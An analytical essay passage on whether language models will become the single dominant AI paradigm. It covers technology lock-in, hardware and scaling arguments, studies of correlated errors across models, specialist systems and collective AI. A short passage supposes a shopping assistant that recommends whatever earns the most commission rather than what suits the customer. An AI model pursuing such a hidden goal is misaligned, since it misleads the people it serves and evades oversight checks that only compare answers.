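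Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, examined typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's design. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, called QWERTY's supposed inefficiency a misconception. If they are right, QWERTY, the favourite example of a market choosing badly, was an adequate choice.

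Economists have also tested in the laboratory whether people get stuck on an inferior platform. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes the result of an experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, in which participants chose repeatedly between two competing platforms. In sixty runs, they never got stuck on the inferior one, even when it had a large head start. A later team repeated the experiment and got the same result, but *Ongoing quest for QWERTY* (2012) reports that the result disappeared after a seemingly harmless change to some of the payoffs. Whether people escape an inferior platform therefore seems to depend on details that are hard to know in advance. Participants in a laboratory can also switch far more easily than a company with a data centre.

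The dispute is about whether markets choose inferior technologies. Neither side denies that one layout took over almost the whole market, and that fact matters more to the question of how many AI paradigms would coexist. Language models could crowd out every other approach by being the best method available or by luck. The difference would matter to someone deciding whether to fund an alternative, because a better method is more likely to exist if language models won by luck.

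### Dominant designs

In the 1970s, the management scholars William Abernathy and James Utterback described a similar narrowing in manufacturing. Firms in a new industry try very different products, because nobody yet knows what customers want or what engineers can build. Eventually one combination of features wins most of the market and becomes the dominant design, as Ford's Model T and the Douglas DC-3 airliner did. Firms then concentrate on making that design better and more cheaply. They buy specialised machinery and train specialised workers, which makes a radical change more expensive.

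Language models appear to have gone through much of this process. Their developers broadly agree on the transformer and the sequence of training stages, and they compete on cost, reliability and details such as how a mixture-of-experts model routes its tokens. But people identify dominant designs most confidently in hindsight. Steam, electric and petrol cars competed in the 1890s, and an observer in 1895 would have had little reason to pick petrol. Arthur suggests that petrol gained its decisive advantage in America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars.

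Another participant in the discussion of Hubinger's argument used military aircraft to argue for similarity. Almost all fighters in the First World War were biplanes with cloth-covered frames, and the main fighters of the Second were metal monoplanes, whichever country built them. A sceptic replied that the degree of similarity depends on what is compared, since fighters are very alike but vehicles as a whole include lorries, submarines and helicopters. The counterargument was that rivals need to match each other at every important job, so each side ends up with similar fighters, lorries and ships.

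On that view, competition reduces the variety of AI systems used for each job, but different jobs can still use very different systems. A single paradigm would dominate AI only if it were the best way to do nearly every job, or good enough that nobody bothered with a separate system. Language models are unusually strong candidates because they are so general. Their weakness at controlling bodies is the clearest reason to doubt that they would dominate.

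### The hardware lottery

Some ideas win because they suit the computers that happen to be available. Hooker (2020) named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery*, using neural networks as the main example. Researchers first described backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each of a network's parameters, in the 1960s, and by 1989 were using it to train image-recognition networks. Deep networks did not gain wide acceptance for another two decades or so. Ordinary processors were bad at the huge matrix multiplications they require, and the specialised AI machines of the 1980s mostly suited programs that manipulated logical rules.

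The solution was the graphics processing unit (GPU), which manufacturers had developed to draw images in video games but which turned out to be very good at multiplying matrices. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Hooker worried that the winners of this lottery would become harder to dislodge. When she wrote, a new chip took two or three years and $30–80 million to develop, so manufacturers designed for methods that were already popular. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. This made it hard for researchers to test whether the idea was good.

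Mamba, the state-space alternative to the transformer, shows how strong this pressure can be. In *The Hyperscale Lottery*, Geens, De Schouwer and colleagues (2026) timed two ways of calculating the memory updates in Mamba's first version on an Nvidia A100 GPU. One processed the tokens in order, and the other did much of the work in parallel. The parallel method needed 58% more arithmetic but ran about 31 times faster.

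*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) explains that even the parallel method could not use the matrix-multiplication units that provide most of a modern AI chip's power. Mamba's inventors therefore introduced Mamba-2 in *Transformers are SSMs* (2024). It rewrites the calculation as matrix multiplication and performs it two to eight times faster, but loses some control over how quickly different parts of its memory fade. Mamba-3 took these changes further to suit data centres that serve many users at once. Geens and colleagues estimate that when serving one user on a small chip, such as a robot might carry, a Mamba-3 model with 880 million parameters takes 22% longer to process its input than the equivalent Mamba-2, and one with 15 million parameters takes 48% longer.

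Mamba survived by adapting to hardware that favoured its competitor. Designers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write software for chips still in development, which helps create a market for them. This is easier for a modest change in architecture than for a method that needs an entirely different kind of computer.

The lottery also protects language models from other paradigms less than it might seem to, because present-day hardware favours deep learning in general. AlphaZero, JEPA and Atlas are all deep neural networks that depend on matrix multiplication, so much of the hardware that companies buy for language models can run them too. Only more specialised chips favour language models over other kinds of deep learning. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed specifically for transformers could discourage work on text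 diffusion, but a diffusion language model would still be a language model. The lottery most disadvantages approaches that need a different sort of calculation, such as networks that communicate in spikes.

### The bitter lesson

A method also needs to improve when given more computing power. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation well eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He thought researchers repeatedly missed this because they planned as if the amount of computation would stay constant. Building in human knowledge is satisfying and helps at first, but progress levels off while computation keeps getting cheaper.

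Sutton's examples come from several fields. In chess, programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat programs that tried to capture human understanding of the game, and the same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes. The chess example fits less neatly than the essay suggests, since Deep Blue also used rules its engineers had written with grandmasters. Still, the pattern is strong enough to explain why developers have spent so much on a method that improves with scale.

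The essay recommends search and learning, the two kinds of method that Sutton thought could use unlimited computation, although many people cite it as an argument for language models. Language models, world models and AlphaZero all learn, and AlphaZero also searches. If one of these turned additional computation into ability more efficiently than the others, the bitter lesson would favour that one, whatever it had learned from. World Labs found that Atlas also improves with more training compute, so scaling is not unique to language models.

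Sutton himself doubts that language models will eventually dominate. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he considers them both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they have made good use of enormous computation but depend on human text, which is finite. He rejects synthetic data as a solution, partly because any artificial world is much simpler than the real one. His colleague Khurram Javed adds that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck.

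In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Sutton, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defended language models as a starting point because they know enough to get some answers right, and reinforcement learning can then improve them through experience. Sutton conceded that combining human knowledge with a scalable method was possible in principle, but said that in practice researchers always became attached to the human knowledge and lost to people with a more scalable method. Patel pointed to models that had learned to solve Olympiad mathematics problems. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case, because a computer can work out the consequences of a mathematical step, while an agent has to discover the consequences of a physical action by trying it.

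The disagreement comes down to how much useful experience a language model can generate once human text runs short. It can generate a great deal in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. If most other work needs slow feedback from the physical world, language models will lose much of their advantage in using computation, though a system that learned only from experience would have to wait for the same feedback.

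### Money, survival and being first

People who say one paradigm will dominate may mean that it will receive most of the money. Language models already do, by a very wide margin. Hooker's company, Adaption Labs, which aims to build AI that needs less computing power, raised $50 million (Kahn, 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*). Rising returns and the hardware lottery help explain why this funding gap might persist.

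One paradigm could dominate without the others dying out. In Arthur's model, the loser gets no new customers after lock-in, but a line of research can survive on very little. While symbolic AI dominated mainstream research from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, a minority kept working on neural networks with unsuitable computers and awkward programming languages. Today's minorities are better equipped. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that Sutton and Javed have started a company to build agents that keep learning from experience. AlphaFold can remain useful to biologists without attracting a large share of AI investment.

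The most important question for forecasters is whether the best-funded paradigm will be the first to surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Funding makes this more likely because it pays for computation and for researchers who can fix a method's weaknesses. How much more likely depends on whether language models keep improving at the tasks they do worst, which a large budget can't guarantee. A language model could reach this milestone while other kinds of AI remained in everyday use for protein prediction and robot control. A small laboratory's system that learned in a different way could also get there first, even if language models had received nearly all the investment for years.

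## How similar today's leading models are

At least ten developers now train language models by nearly the same method, partly because copying what works is cheaper than inventing an alternative. Their models could still turn out quite different. To check whether they do, researchers have mostly compared the models' mistakes, but also their answers to questions with no correct answer and the internal numbers the models use to represent words and images.

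### Counting shared mistakes

Mistakes are more revealing than correct answers, since two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Suppose two models each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the second model fails on a fifth of the 200 questions that the first gets wrong, so both fail on 40. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both fail on 104. (A correlation of 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same 200.) Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for the rate of joint errors:

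*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and *ρ* is the correlation. With both error rates at 0.2, this becomes 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers chosen by 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and by 349 models on 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options, from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because test writers often include one wrong option that is more tempting than the others.

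Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by about seven percentage points on Hugging Face and two on Helm. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when the models came from different companies. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

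Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy more carefully. Their measure has the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the example above, independent models would both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. A correlation of 0.4 raises the observed agreement to 80.8%, and the formula gives 0.4. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gave to every option. The team applied it to 130 models on two difficult sets of questions, comparing each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

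### Replications on newer models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer to each of the 1,000 items was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent voters:

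9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Kohli's figure for people is 5.8, so people's errors are correlated too, but much less.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a pool of 15 models answering a mixture of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, the correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a developer's family and 0.46 across families. Chen also gave 67 models from 21 developers the same 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between all the pairs predicts only 2.3%, so comparing models two at a time may miss some of the failures they share. But 17 problems is a small number, and a few mistakes in the answer key would also raise the count.

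Gorbett and colleagues gave true and false statements to 15 open models and used simple classifiers to read whether each model treated a statement as true from its internal activity. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models in different families. For comparison, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between separate runs of the same model on forecasting questions. The last column of this table applies the formula to each correlation.

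| Pair of models | Correlation of errors | Both wrong, if each is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4% |
| Different families (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.26 | 8% |
| Mostly different families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 10% |
| Different families (Chen) | 0.46 | 11% |
| Same family (Chen) | 0.53 | 12% |
| Two runs of one model (*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*) | 0.68 | 15% |
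| Identical errors | 1 | 20% |

The tasks differ between sources, so small differences between their rows mean little. But within Chen's pool, switching to another developer's model would only reduce the joint errors from about 12% to 11%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a still higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Some of the similarity between models is unavoidable, because a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

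Leading models share some very specific errors. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) covers 199,840 responses from five leading models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checks the software packages those responses mention against the official registries. All five models recommended the same 104 nonexistent packages.

### Whether hard questions explain the correlation

Errors can be correlated even if the models have nothing in common. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are so easy that both models get them all right, and each model gets 60% of the other half right. Each is still 80% accurate. If their errors on the 500 hard questions are independent, both models fail on 16% of them. That makes 80 joint errors instead of 40, and a correlation of 0.25 that comes entirely from the test's mix of easy and hard questions.

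Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues used, allowing for the difficulty of each question, which they estimated from the models' own results. The unexplained correlation shrank considerably, and for some pairs of models became slightly negative.

This correction may go too far, because if all language models share a blind spot, any question that falls into it will look difficult. Jo and colleagues showed this with a set of simple prediction programs built in the same way. The errors looked independent when they analysed only these programs, and the similarity appeared once they added programs of other types. They also proved that a flexible enough account of the questions and models can explain away any correlation. Even so, the Hugging Face models fell into clusters that seemed to match their origins,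 such as a common developer or family, which is good evidence of some real similarity.

Difficulty for people is a fairer standard because it doesn't depend on the models. Kohli measured this difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed about an item, and found that it explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. Some questions therefore seem to be hard for language models but not for people, as one would expect if the models all belonged to one paradigm.

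### Open-ended answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the lists were. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

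Random pairs are a poor comparison because they usually concern different subjects. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as metaphors likening time to a river and to a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the measured similarity came from answering the same request. That did not account for all of it, since pairs in the original research scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

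Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team had a usable set of human answers for comparison.

For *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues asked 16 models and 301 people to name any city, any colour, any flower and so on, for 12 topics. With no reason to match or differ, two people gave the same answer 14% of the time, two different models 36%, and two copies of one model 58%. When the instructions rewarded different answers, copies of one model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The people all lived in the United States, so a worldwide group might have matched less. This is the clearest evidence that models are more alike than people, although it covers only very short answers.

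Models may still differ in style. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compares texts that models such as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from identical prompts, and argues that each model has its own idiolect, or individual way of using language. This is compatible with the other findings, because two models can express the same idea in different words.

### Internal representations

A neural network represents each word or image as a list of numbers, and the distances between these lists show which words or images it treats as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision models and language models get larger, these distances become more alike across the two, although one learns from images and the other from text. They suggest that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they name after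 Plato's theory of ideal forms.

In Balestriero and LeCun's nearest-neighbour test, a large language model and a vision network shared only about 15% of each item's neighbours. But if the test contained 1,000 items, they would share about 1% by chance, so networks trained on different material do have something in common.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between better performance and greater similarity appears only with this nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues also challenge the hypothesis on technical grounds in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), they argue that some of the apparent convergence may come from a growing number of possible accidental correlations.

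*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different networks' representations align but rejects the idea that they converge on reality. A simpler possibility is that networks trained on text and photographs converge on human interests, because people choose what to write about and photograph.

### Competing explanations

If today's models are alike because they are all converging on the same representation of reality, models built on a different paradigm should eventually resemble them too. The other explanations don't predict this.

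The simplest explanation for the similarity is that the models learned from much the same text. A misconception common online would then reach all of them. Training on one another's outputs would have a similar effect and would better explain why models produce identical phrases. Jiang and colleagues suggest both possibilities but cannot test them, because developers keep their training data secret. Goel and colleagues compared models from different developers partly to avoid counting models derived from one another, but two companies can still train on text from the same third model.

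Architecture seems less important. In Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face data, models with the same architecture agreed on their errors about eight percentage points more often, but some of those models may also share training data or a common ancestor. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that switching to an alternative architecture such as Mamba may not add much diversity. The later stages of training may matter more. The trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* attributes this similarity to training on human preferences.

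Convergence on reality would explain why more accurate models are more similar, but it explains shared correct answers better than shared mistakes such as the 104 nonexistent software packages, which correspond to nothing in reality. More accurate models have also tended to learn from more of the available text, so their training data probably overlap more. So I think shared data and training methods are more likely to be the main cause of the shared mistakes, though convergence on reality may contribute to the similarity between vision and language models.

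A better test would give the same questions to language models and to a system trained on something other than text. Nearly all the research compares language models with one another, partly because a network trained only on video can't answer general-knowledge questions. Researchers could instead have both kinds of system predict physical events, such as which way a stack of boxes will fall, and see whether they make the same mistakes.

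### Answers and goals

Models that give the same answers could still have different goals. Two shopping assistants might recommend the same laptop, one because it suits the customer and the other because it earns the highest commission. Their recommendations would differ only when the most suitable laptop earned a lower commission. Tests of mathematics or general knowledge contain hardly any situations like this, so they can't settle the dispute between Hubinger and Shah about whether AI systems built in the same way would be equally well aligned. Researchers would need to test the models in situations where different goals lead to different choices.

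## Why several kinds of AI might last side by side

Leading language models share many of their mistakes, so a system that learned from something other than text might be right where all of them are wrong, which would be one reason to keep it. People who expect lasting variety also argue that specialists do particular jobs better or more cheaply, and that a group of AI systems could become superhuman before any single member did. These arguments make a good case for many AI systems coexisting, but a weaker one for many paradigms.

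### Comprehensive AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the best-known case for specialized AI systems. It proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited task and can together do anything people want done. Many people at the time instead pictured superintelligence as a single agent that would pursue its own goals and rewrite itself.

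His main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends once it has translated the text. If developers trained it to be efficient as well as accurate, it would have no reason to use computation for anything else. Larger jobs, such as designing a spacecraft, would need many services, including some that coordinate the others.

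The collection is general because one of its services is developing new services. When a client asks for something new, development systems interpret the request, build a suitable system, test it and improve it after use. Drexler therefore saw little practical reason to put every ability into one agent, since no single task requires them all. He still thought somebody would probably build one, because so many people want to.

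Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that services would replace people in most difficult jobs well before one system could do everything, but doubted that the services would stay competitive once such a system existed. Some tasks can't easily be divided among services. To write an essay about a complicated idea, for example, a person has to keep the whole idea in mind while drawing on wide background knowledge, and it is hard to see how one service could understand the idea and another write the essay. Ngo also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services needed similar faculties, it would be more efficient to combine them.

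Events soon supported Ngo's second point. OpenAI published GPT-2, an early language model, a month after Drexler's report. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler acknowledged expecting specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He maintained that the services model still fitted, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and prompts. But if services are built this way, thousands of them could depend on one paradigm.

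### Domain-specific superintelligence

A newer paper, *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), argues that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, which already have explicit formal structures. For other fields, it proposes building such structures first and then using them to train small models, each of which would be superhuman in one domain.

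In medicine the structure is a knowledge graph, a collection of facts that each relate two things. For example, metformin treats type 2 diabetes, type 2 diabetes can damage the kidneys, and severe kidney damage rules out metformin. A program can follow these links to write a question about when a diabetic patient should stop taking the drug, along with the reasoning that leads to the answer. The small model trains on thousands of these questions. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for following the right chain of facts as well as for reaching the right answer.

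Belova and colleagues report that a model with 14 billion parameters, trained on chains of one to three links, could answer questions that needed four or five. On the hardest questions it beat the much larger GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They imagine "societies" of such models, in which a coordinating model might split a question about diabetic kidney disease among specialist models for kidneys, hearts and drugs, then check their combined answer against clinical guidelines. If the guidelines on drugs changed, a hospital could replace the drug model without retraining the others.

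The medical result is impressive, but the test suited the small model because the questions followed chains of facts much like those in its training data. Both larger models also now have stronger successors.

### Three tests of the specialists

Mathematics is the clearest case of a general model taking over specialists' work. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that applied the rules of geometry, and it was trained on 300 million machine-checked examples. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. A year later, a version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard working directly from the ordinary English problems.

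In medicine the specialist did better, at least on that test, but it was hardly an alternative to language models. QwQ-Med-3, an earlier specialist from the same line of work, is itself a language model. Its developers took a general reasoning model from Alibaba and trained it on about 24,000 medical reasoning tasks.

The evidence from robotics is mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra's tests with a simulated humanoid show that a general model can do some of this work, but not reliably. The small controller in *JEPA Dots* succeeded more often, though on different tasks, and it relied on a ready-made language network to process its instructions. In 2025, Google DeepMind took an approach between these two with Gemini Robotics, a version of Gemini trained further to produce robot movements. Such a system needs both text and records of movement, so it combines two paradigms more closely than a language model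 that sends orders to a separate controller.

General models have replaced specialized ones most easily where the work consists of text or symbols. In robotics they have needed a new kind of data, and developers may find it cheaper to add that data to a general model than to maintain a separate system.

### The argument from diversity

Even if a general model were better than every specialist, a varied team might still beat it. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) use the history of science to argue this in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on the bacterial theory, which turned out to be right. They argue that varied groups search more widely, settle less quickly on a wrong answer, and can have some members be careful while others take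 risks. AI teams could have these advantages without the personal friction that makes disagreement difficult for humans.

Much of the theory behind this comes from Hong and Page (2004), whose *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* describes a model in which a team chosen at random from a varied pool of capable solvers beat a team of the pool's best performers. Page explained that the best performers tend to approach a problem in similar ways (University of Michigan, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, 2004). *The Logic of Diversity* compares the process to solvers taking turns, each starting where the last one stopped.

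A small example shows how a weak solver can help. Suppose ten designs stand in a row, with scores of

10, 5, 30, 20, 8, 60, 40, 50, 55, 90.

One solver looks two and three places ahead and moves to any better design it finds. From the first design, it moves to one that scores 30 and then to one that scores 60, where it gets stuck because the designs it can see score only 50 and 55. A second copy of this solver would get stuck in the same place. Another solver looks one and four places ahead. On its own it never leaves the first design, but if it starts from the design that scores 60, it finds the design that scores 90.

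Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which assumes that no solver always finds the best answer but that someone in the pool can improve on any inferior one. As the pool grows, its top performers become more alike, until they are in effect copies of the best solver and get stuck on the same answers. A large enough random team almost certainly includes someone who can improve on those answers, but it may have to be very large. If only 1% of the pool can improve on a particular answer, the probability that a random team of *N* includes none of them is 0.99^*N*, which is 90% for a team of ten and less than 1% for a team of 500.

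In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson called these arguments fundamentally flawed and an example of the misuse of mathematics in the social sciences. The theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it compares a team that can always get unstuck with a team of near-copies that can't. The simulation results also depend on Hong and Page's choice to scatter good and bad solutions at random. On smoother landscapes, where similar solutions have similar scores, teams of top performers can do better. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated the work, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models don't reliably show when.

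The theorem's assumption that the best team consists of exact copies is unrealistic for human experts but realistic for AI, because a company can run its best model a thousand times. The assumption that someone can always help is more doubtful. Chen's mathematics problems included some that no tested language model solved, so a team of those models could not have relied on a member who already knew the answer. The theorem also assumes that everyone can tell which of two solutions is better. A proof checker can do this for mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for legal strategy.

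Singer and Garzino Demo don't count a mixture-of-experts model as a varied team, because its parts train together towards one objective. They also exclude a single model that criticises its own work, because it has the same blind spots when reviewing the work as when producing it. They accept copies of a model that choose their words more randomly or receive different instructions, but they expect the deepest differences to come from different training data or architectures. Only some of these differences would create a new paradigm, and choosing another developer's language model seems to add little variety on its own.

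Companies also might not pay for variety, even if it is valuable. A company with a fixed budget would fund a second kind of AI only if that improved its results more than spending the same money on its best model.

### A collective that becomes superhuman first

Genewein and colleagues consider whether many AGI systems could together form a superintelligence. One possibility is a fully automated company that acts as a "group agent", with aims and beliefs that belong to the company rather than to any individual member. Another is an economy in which AI agents trade services, and prices and auctions guide their work with no one in charge.

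Central control might work much better for AI than for people. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because nobody can talk to 100,000 employees, but an AI chief executive almost could. Copies of one model can also combine what each has learned by averaging the changes that training would make to their parameters. This works because their networks are identical, so a language model and a protein predictor can't do it.

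According to Genewein and colleagues, human groups gain intelligence mainly by working in parallel and by combining different specialities. Today's AI teams mostly gain from parallel work, since their specialists are often the same model with different instructions. Whether such uniform teams can achieve more than the combined output of their members working separately is an open question.

Parallel work has a limit that doesn't depend on intelligence. If 5% of a project consists of steps that must follow one another, a thousand copies can finish it at most

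1 / (0.05 + 0.95/1000) ≈ 20

times sooner than one copy could. Copies are even less useful for catching one another's mistakes. By Kohli's formula, a thousand copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.68, the figure for repeated runs of one model, are worth

1000 / (1 + 999 × 0.68) ≈ 1.5

independent voters. A thousand different language models with Chen's cross-family correlation of 0.46 would be worth about 2.2.

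A thousand copies of one model are a large workforce but only one kind of AI. They remain one kind even if they get different instructions or extra training on different legal or medical texts, because they all still depend on learning from text. If such a workforce became the first superintelligence, it would have done so with only one paradigm.

A collective could also mix several kinds of AI. Belova and colleagues describe agents that use AlphaFold when they need a protein's structure instead of trying to predict it themselves. One could test whether such a collective depends on several paradigms by removing each specialist in turn and checking whether the rest still outperformed human experts. If the language models could replace the missing specialist, perhaps by training a new one, the original would have been convenient but not necessary.

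### When specialists survive

The most obvious reason a specialist might remain in use is that it costs less to run, but the savings can be smaller than they look. The K2 flagship uses only about 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters for each token, so a specialist with 14 billion parameters would need about three-fifths as much computation. The specialist saves much more memory. At four bits per parameter, it takes up 7 gigabytes and could run on a good laptop, while the flagship needs about 188 gigabytes.

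A specialist must also save enough to cover the cost of building it. If it costs $2 million to build and saves half a cent per use, it breaks even after 400 million uses. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. A year later, the same specialist would save at most an eighth of a cent per use, so one built then would need at least 1.6 billion uses to break even. Specialists therefore have to become cheaper to build as well as to run, which is why Belova and colleagues want to automate the creation of knowledge graphs and training questions.

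Speed protects specialised systems from replacement for longer where a late answer is useless. A robot that is about to drop a glass can't wait for a model in a distant data centre to work out what to do. Small, fast planners such as LeWorldModel suit this work well. A general model might still choose the robot's next task while a separate system controlled its grip.

Private data can also help specialized models last alongside general ones. Hospitals and engineering firms hold records that they never publish, and a model trained on them may have information that Claude or Gemini lacks. However, a firm can also give a general model its documents along with a question, without training a new model. This works less well for data that isn't text, such as measurements of proteins or recordings from a robot's joints, because a system usually has to train on large amounts of such data before it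 can use them.

The strongest reason to keep other paradigms is that general models do some tasks badly, but that reason lasts only as long as the weakness does. General models were weak at olympiad geometry in 2024 but no longer were a year later. They may stay weak at protein prediction for longer, partly because developers have little reason to teach a language model this skill if it can call on AlphaFold. Cheap specialist models for medicine and law could multiply for years, but nearly all of them could still be small language models.

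## Whether a new paradigm could overtake language models

Language models could lead for years without a close competitor, and the first superhuman system could still come from a new paradigm that hardly anyone had noticed. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks the change would be very sudden. Scott Alexander thinks a new paradigm might arrive soon but would continue the existing trend with barely a pause.

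### Byrnes's argument

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues from the human brain that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered yet. The brain's outer layer, the cortex, has about 100 million repeating units with much the same structure, and Byrnes regards it as a general learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. The brain's design has to fit in the human genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this brain invented farming, science and computers, none of which had much to do with survival on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but simulations based on them have no practical use.

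His second step is the belief that language models lack this core and will never reach superintelligence, however much developers enlarge them, reward them for correct answers or add tools. He does not defend this belief in the essay. As an example of what is missing, he says people can found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue, while no AI in 2025 was close to doing so without human help.

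Third, Byrnes expects the new method to need very little computation. Learning methods differ in how much they gain from extra computation, so the amount needed to train a language model does not show how much another method would need. He guesses, based on his view of what the brain computes, that one consumer graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch. That would be about a thousandth of the computation that developers were using to train language models in 2022.

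Finally, Byrnes thinks that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive result from superintelligence, whereas the same progress takes millions of person-years in the scenario *AI 2027*. His estimate is so much lower because he expects brain-like AI to acquire skills differently. Developers now collect data and build exercises to teach a model a new field. But people all share roughly one brain design, and a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours without any change to that design. An AI that could do the same would need little further development. Byrnes later told the podcast Doom Debates that a million human-level AIs that ran a hundred times faster than people and shared their thoughts would already be a superintelligence.

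On this account, the new paradigm would coexist with language models only briefly before surpassing them. Byrnes tentatively expected AGI in 5 to 25 years. The brain is good evidence that a more efficient learning method is possible, since a language model trains on tens of thousands of human lifetimes' worth of data. It is much weaker evidence that a few people who had part of such a method could quickly finish it.

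### Objections

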